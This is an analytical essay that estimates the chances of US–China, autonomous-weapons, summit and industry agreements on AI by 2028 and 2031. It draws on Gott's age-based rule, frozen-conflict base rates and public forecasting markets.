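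Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, accepts that the slogan is a reasonable default for most questions but argues that it fails for events without precedent, such as Covid. On 31 January 2020 the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether the new virus would become a deadly pandemic, and answered "No". Zucker also thinks that people have a private reason to play down rare dangers, since a false alarm damages one person's reputation at once, while everybody shares the harm from a missed warning. This incentive works against the impatience that Hoga and Lehmann describe, and which of the two is stronger may depend on whether a forecaster earns points on a website or a salary in an institution.

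Zucker bases part of the argument on Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, whose predictions, he writes, barely beat chance. Tetlock and colleagues reject that reading, saying the experts did better than random guessing but struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past rates. The earlier study therefore gives some support for starting from past rates, though it doesn't support the view that forecasting is useless.

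Betting markets are some evidence that forecasters don't generally overpredict. According to Zucker, events that Kalshi and Polymarket price at 70% happen about 70% of the time. But that covers tens of thousands of questions on all subjects, and prices for a distant treaty could still be too high. Anyone who bets against the treaty may have to leave money tied up until the deadline, which could discourage those bets and keep the price of "yes" up, much as impatience raises forecasts on Metaculus.

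Some breakthroughs surprised almost everyone, such as the missile treaty of 1987 and the Namibian settlement of 1988. Other talks failed even though mediators thought they were close to a deal, such as those over Nagorno-Karabakh. People remember both kinds of case because the outcome was a surprise, so these examples do not show how often surprises occur. The mediators also did not publish probabilities, and verbal forecasts are hard to score. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy it was "fair", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

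Zucker counts AI among the subjects that have no precedent. If that is right, forecasters should put less weight on the rates of agreement in older deadlocks. Agreement is not necessarily more likely than those rates imply, though, because a shock can help or hinder talks.

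## A worked estimate for today's AI deadlocks

By the end of 2028, the United States and China have roughly an even chance of publishing a joint text about some danger from AI, and a 2% to 5% chance of reaching a binding agreement to limit it. The states in the weapons talks are more likely to settle for guidelines or extend their work again than to adopt a treaty. These estimates are based on how long each deadlock has lasted and the rate at which past deadlocks ended, adjusted for public forecasts and what is unusual about AI. The adjustments rely on judgement, so the assumptions matter more than the exact figures.

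### What age alone implies

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. If nothing is special about the moment at which somebody observes it, that moment is as likely to fall in the first half of its life as in the second. There is then an even chance that it will last at least as long again. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, gives the general form, in which the chance of lasting at least Y times the present age is 1/(1 + Y). For a deadlock of age a, another y years is y/a times its age, so the chance that it ends within those years is:

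1 − 1/(1 + y/a) = y/(a + y)

The weapons talks are about 12.5 years old, so the chance that their deadlock ends within two years is 2/14.5, or 14%. American and Chinese officials first met about AI safety 2.56 years ago, so the same calculation gives 2/4.56, or 44%, for their talks. Other start dates give very different answers.

| Talks | Counted from | Age in years | Ends within two years | Ends within five years |
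|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | First informal meeting, 2014 | 12.5 | 14% | 29% |
| Weapons | First meeting of the expert group, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 36% |
| Weapons | New mandate, November 2026 | 0.04 | 98% | 99% |
| US–China | Presidents agree to hold talks, November 2023 | 3.05 | 40% | 62% |
| US–China | First official meeting, May 2024 | 2.56 | 44% | 66% |
| US–China | Beijing summit, May 2026 | 0.55 | 78% | 90% |
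| US–China | Washington summit, September 2026 | 0.2 | 91% | 96% |

The 2014 and May 2024 dates are the best ones to use, because neither the new weapons mandate nor the two US–China summits settled the main dispute. The later US–China dates are still plausible, since CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), on the May summit, and a Reuters report on the September summit, quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), both refer to launching a dialogue.

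The rule also doesn't distinguish between kinds of ending. Its 14% includes the chance that the parties give up, and its 44% would cover anything from an incident hotline to an inspection regime.

### Where the rule breaks down

Gott's rule assumes that nothing but the age is known. Caves argues that it works only for things with no identifiable time scale. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died, none having doubled its age.

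Caves also shows that the rule fails for very young things, using the example of a one-month-old baby, to whom it gives a 2.5% chance of dying before the next day's baseball game. The 98% estimate for the new weapons mandate is wrong for the same reason.

Negotiations have no biological lifespan, so diplomats could keep meeting for fifty years. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) describes Lindy's law, a pattern in which the older a non-perishable thing such as a technology is, the longer it can be expected to last. The law is therefore a reasonable first guess for a deadlock about which little is known. But a good deal is known about these two deadlocks, including the dates of the next decisions and who can block them.

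Frozen conflicts can be used to test Gott's rule, which implies that a deadlock that has lasted a years has a 1/a chance per year of ending. That is 8% a year for the weapons talks and 39% for the US–China talks. The frozen conflicts spent a combined 729 years beyond their tenth year. If the average ages in the three older groups were roughly 15, 25 and 40 years, the rule predicts about 33 endings, but there were 15. This suggests that the 14% estimate for the weapons talks should be closer to 7%, which includes some chance of the talks ending without agreement.

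At the overall rate for frozen conflicts, 3% end within two years, and 2% end in a peaceful settlement. The rate for signed trade treaties would give 58%, but only because the data leave out talks that failed. The trade figure might fit talks on an incident channel that both governments want. The frozen-conflict figures are a better fit for talks on a limit on training, because neither government has yet accepted the idea.

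### What forecasters expect

Few people have publicly forecast AI agreements, and even fewer have done so recently. The RAND platform that hosted the Ukraine ceasefire question has closed. Most of the remaining forecasts are on Metaculus and on Manifold, where people bet with play money.

The most relevant Metaculus question is "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" In June 2026 the forecast was 9%. One older question is whether both countries will have signed "any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development", and another is whether both will be party to one. A fourth, *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, requires at least three members of the G7 group of rich democracies to take part.

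The last column of the table applies the rough correction for Metaculus forecasters (0.94 times the forecast, minus 0.04).

| Event | Date of forecast | Forecast | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI, before 2029 | June 2026 | 9% | 4% |
| New AI safety organisation with three G7 members, before 2029 | July 2026 | 35% | 29% |
| US and China party to an AI treaty by 2030 | August 2025 | 16% | 11% |
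| US and China party to an AI treaty by 2035 | August 2025 | 25% | 19% |
| US and China have signed an AI treaty by 2030 | August 2025 | 26% | 20% |
| US and China have signed an AI treaty by 2035 | August 2025 | 40% | 33% |

In January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* was a 35% chance of a signature by 2030, based on 19 forecasters. Seven months later it was 26%. The shorter time left explains about three of those nine points. President Trump's return to office between the two forecasts may explain some of the rest.

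Manifold's markets are even more thinly traded. In March 2026, its *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which had nine traders, gave a 23% chance of one by the end of 2033. This market is the closest match to binding limits with verification, because it requires real enforcement. But it would also count a halt by an American-led coalition that threatened everyone else with sanctions or worse, which would not end a deadlock by agreement. Manifold's *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?* gave a 34% chance of a US–China treaty by 2030 that uses security features in chips and may be non-binding. Only three people had traded on it, so the figure means little.

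Two forecasting questions have closed and a third is about to. Metaculus forecasters gave an earlier US–China treaty a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. In October 2025, traders gave a 14% chance to Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, which required a promise by the labs before 2026 to constrain their models' capabilities. The labs issued no such statement. The third question, on a US–China agreement to restrict AI research before 2027, stood at 6% in March and has under four weeks left. If all three probabilities were right, there would be an 80% chance that none of these events happened, so this record is no evidence that forecasters were too hopeful.

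Experts have mostly given their views in words rather than numbers. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement when Trump and Xi met in Washington. A day later, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping deal unlikely but narrower cooperation possible. The two presidents then agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, which fits both predictions, since both were so vague about the level of agreement that they would be hard to get wrong.

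Brandt and Segal surveyed 362 people from April to June 2026 for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. More than 80% expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent, and the most common view was that a US–China deal was the most likely way to start a binding agreement among many countries. Brandt and Segal did not ask how likely such a deal was. Most respondents lived in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older.

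### Adjusting for AI

People most often suggest adjusting the estimate for a serious accident. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event does happen, they gave a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, or roughly 3% a year.

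An accident would not guarantee a binding deal. Suppose the chance of a peaceful settlement by the end of 2031 is 5% without an accident, as the frozen conflicts imply, and 30% with one. The overall chance is then 0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 30%, or about 9%. The 30% is a guess, and it may be too high for an accident late in the period. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and charts* cites Oliver Guest's estimate that an agreement would take about four years after American and Chinese elites grasp the danger, but gives its own estimate of one or two. The limited test ban was agreed nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but the negotiators already had a draft.

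The public forecasts presumably allow for accidents already, so raising them for the same reason would count the effect twice.

Fast progress in AI may frighten governments or tempt them to race, so it makes estimates of a deadlock's length less certain without clearly raising or lowering them. Finke expects governments to reassess AI more quickly than other fields, and so to prefer agreements they can leave. The paper recommends a fixed term and only four months' notice for withdrawal. Such a deal should be easier to reach than a permanent one, but it could end within months.

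Scheduled events matter more than usual because several fall close together.

| Date | Event | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards due under the White House accord with six companies | How firm the companies' promises are |
| 2027 | Britain chairs the G20 and promotes its Manchester Compact | A non-binding text on oversight and disclosure |
| 2027 | UN Global Dialogue meets in New York | Probably little beyond another meeting |
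| 2027 | Five-yearly congress of the Chinese Communist Party | Who leads China, and how secure that leader is |
| 2027 and 2028 | Weapons group drafts its text, after which states decide its legal force | Guidelines, a protocol or another mandate |
| November 2028 | US presidential election | Whether Chinese leaders prefer to wait |
| January 2029 | President Trump's term ends | Any arrangement that rests on his relationship with Xi |

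People in charge of talks tend to call the next date decisive. FIIA's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said this of 2026 for autonomous weapons. That year ended with drafting extended for two more years. The dates do still affect when agreement is likely. The weapons talks are very unlikely to produce a final text in 2027, and most of their chance of producing one falls in the last weeks of 2028.

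### Estimates by arena

All four arenas have already reached the first level, a mandate or at least a habit of talking, and will probably keep it. The chance that talks will still be going at the end of 2028, or will have ended in agreement, is probably 85–95% for autonomous weapons, over 95% for the summits and the UN, 70–90% for the companies, and 65–85% for the United States and China, whose last dialogue lapsed after one meeting.

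Each cell in the table gives the chance of reaching that level or higher by the end of 2028, followed by the chance by the end of 2031.

| Arena | What counts | Non-binding text (2) | Binding agreement (3) | Binding limits with verification (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A finished text by the Convention's parties, or a treaty among some of them | 25–50%, then 45–70% | 2–7%, then 15–35% | Under 1%, then under 2% |
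| United States and China | For level 2, words on an AI danger in both governments' accounts; above that, limits on AI | 40–60%, then 60–80% | 2–5%, then 5–12% | Under 3%, then 1–6% |
| Summits and the UN | Limits on dangerous models that both the US and China accept | 5–15%, then 8–20% | 1–3%, then 2–6% | Under 1%, then under 3% |
| Companies | A joint commitment by at least three leading developers on pace | 15–30%, then 20–40% | 2–6%, then 2–8% | 1–3%, then 1–4% |

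For autonomous weapons, the level-2 figure of 27–49% is the product of two probabilities. The group has perhaps a 60–75% chance of agreeing on a text by the end of 2028, since it managed to finish its last report and the United States says it wants guidelines. If it does, the parties have a 45–65% chance of adopting that text as final. Many supporters of a treaty would rather pass the text on to another round, because accepting guidelines would weaken their case for binding rules.

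The chance of a binding treaty by 2031 depends mostly on whether its supporters move the negotiations out of Geneva. If there is a 25–45% chance that they do, and a 50–65% chance that they then finish a treaty in time, the chance of a treaty by this route is 13–29%. Adding a 3–8% chance of a protocol in Geneva raises the total to 15–35%. A treaty that includes Russia and the United States has only that 3–8% chance. A General Assembly vote to open negotiations in New York would raise the total most, probably to above 50%. The total would fall most if Austria, Brazil and the other leading supporters accepted guidelines and stopped seeking a treaty.

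Of the six US–China presidential meetings since November 2023, only the one in Lima put a sentence on AI danger into both governments' accounts, and that sentence concerned nuclear weapons. If each further meeting has the same one-in-six chance of producing such a sentence, the chance of at least one more is 42–60% with three to five meetings by the end of 2028, and 60–81% with five to nine by the end of 2031. The age rule's 44% falls inside the first range, but an incident protocol would meet this standard without limiting the race to train stronger models.

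Three sources give similar probabilities of a binding limit by the end of 2028 and by the end of 2031. The corrected forecast of 4% before 2029 implies about 1.8% a year, or 4% and 9% by those dates. The corrected forecast of 11% by 2030 implies 2.6% a year, or 5% and 12%. The peaceful-settlement rate for frozen conflicts gives 2% and 5%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasts come from few people and the conflicts are only loosely comparable. The estimate for level 4 assumes that between a fifth and a half of binding deals would include verification.

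An American offer to relax chip controls in return for verified limits would raise the binding estimate most, because it would show that the United States would trade part of its lead. A deadly accident that neither government could blame on the other might raise it almost as much. A collapse of the trade truce would lower the estimate most, though a published incident protocol that survived the collapse would partly offset the drop.

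The summits also depend on the United States and China. If the two agree a joint text, there is a one-in-eight to one-in-four chance that it goes beyond incidents to limits on models and that a wider group copies it. Combined with the chance of a joint text, that gives 5–15% by the end of 2028. The estimate for binding agreements is half the US–China figure. The estimate for a new safety organisation is much higher, at 29%, because three G7 countries could found one without the United States. The level-2 estimate would rise most if the Manchester Compact named a threshold above which models need outside checks and both China and the United States signed. It would fall most if the United States refused to sign again, as it did in Paris.

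For a company pact, the developers need legal cover (40–60% likely) and an agreed measure of pace (50–65%), and the government must not impose its own rule first (75–80%). Multiplying these gives a 15–31% chance of a pact. Governments may well act first. The institute's experts put the chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first release on safety grounds at 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, although both had already been released.

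Contracts among competitors carry the most legal risk, so perhaps only a tenth to a fifth of pacts would be binding. An antitrust exemption from Congress would raise the company estimates most. If the companies got the exemption and still announced nothing within six months, those estimates should fall by more than half.
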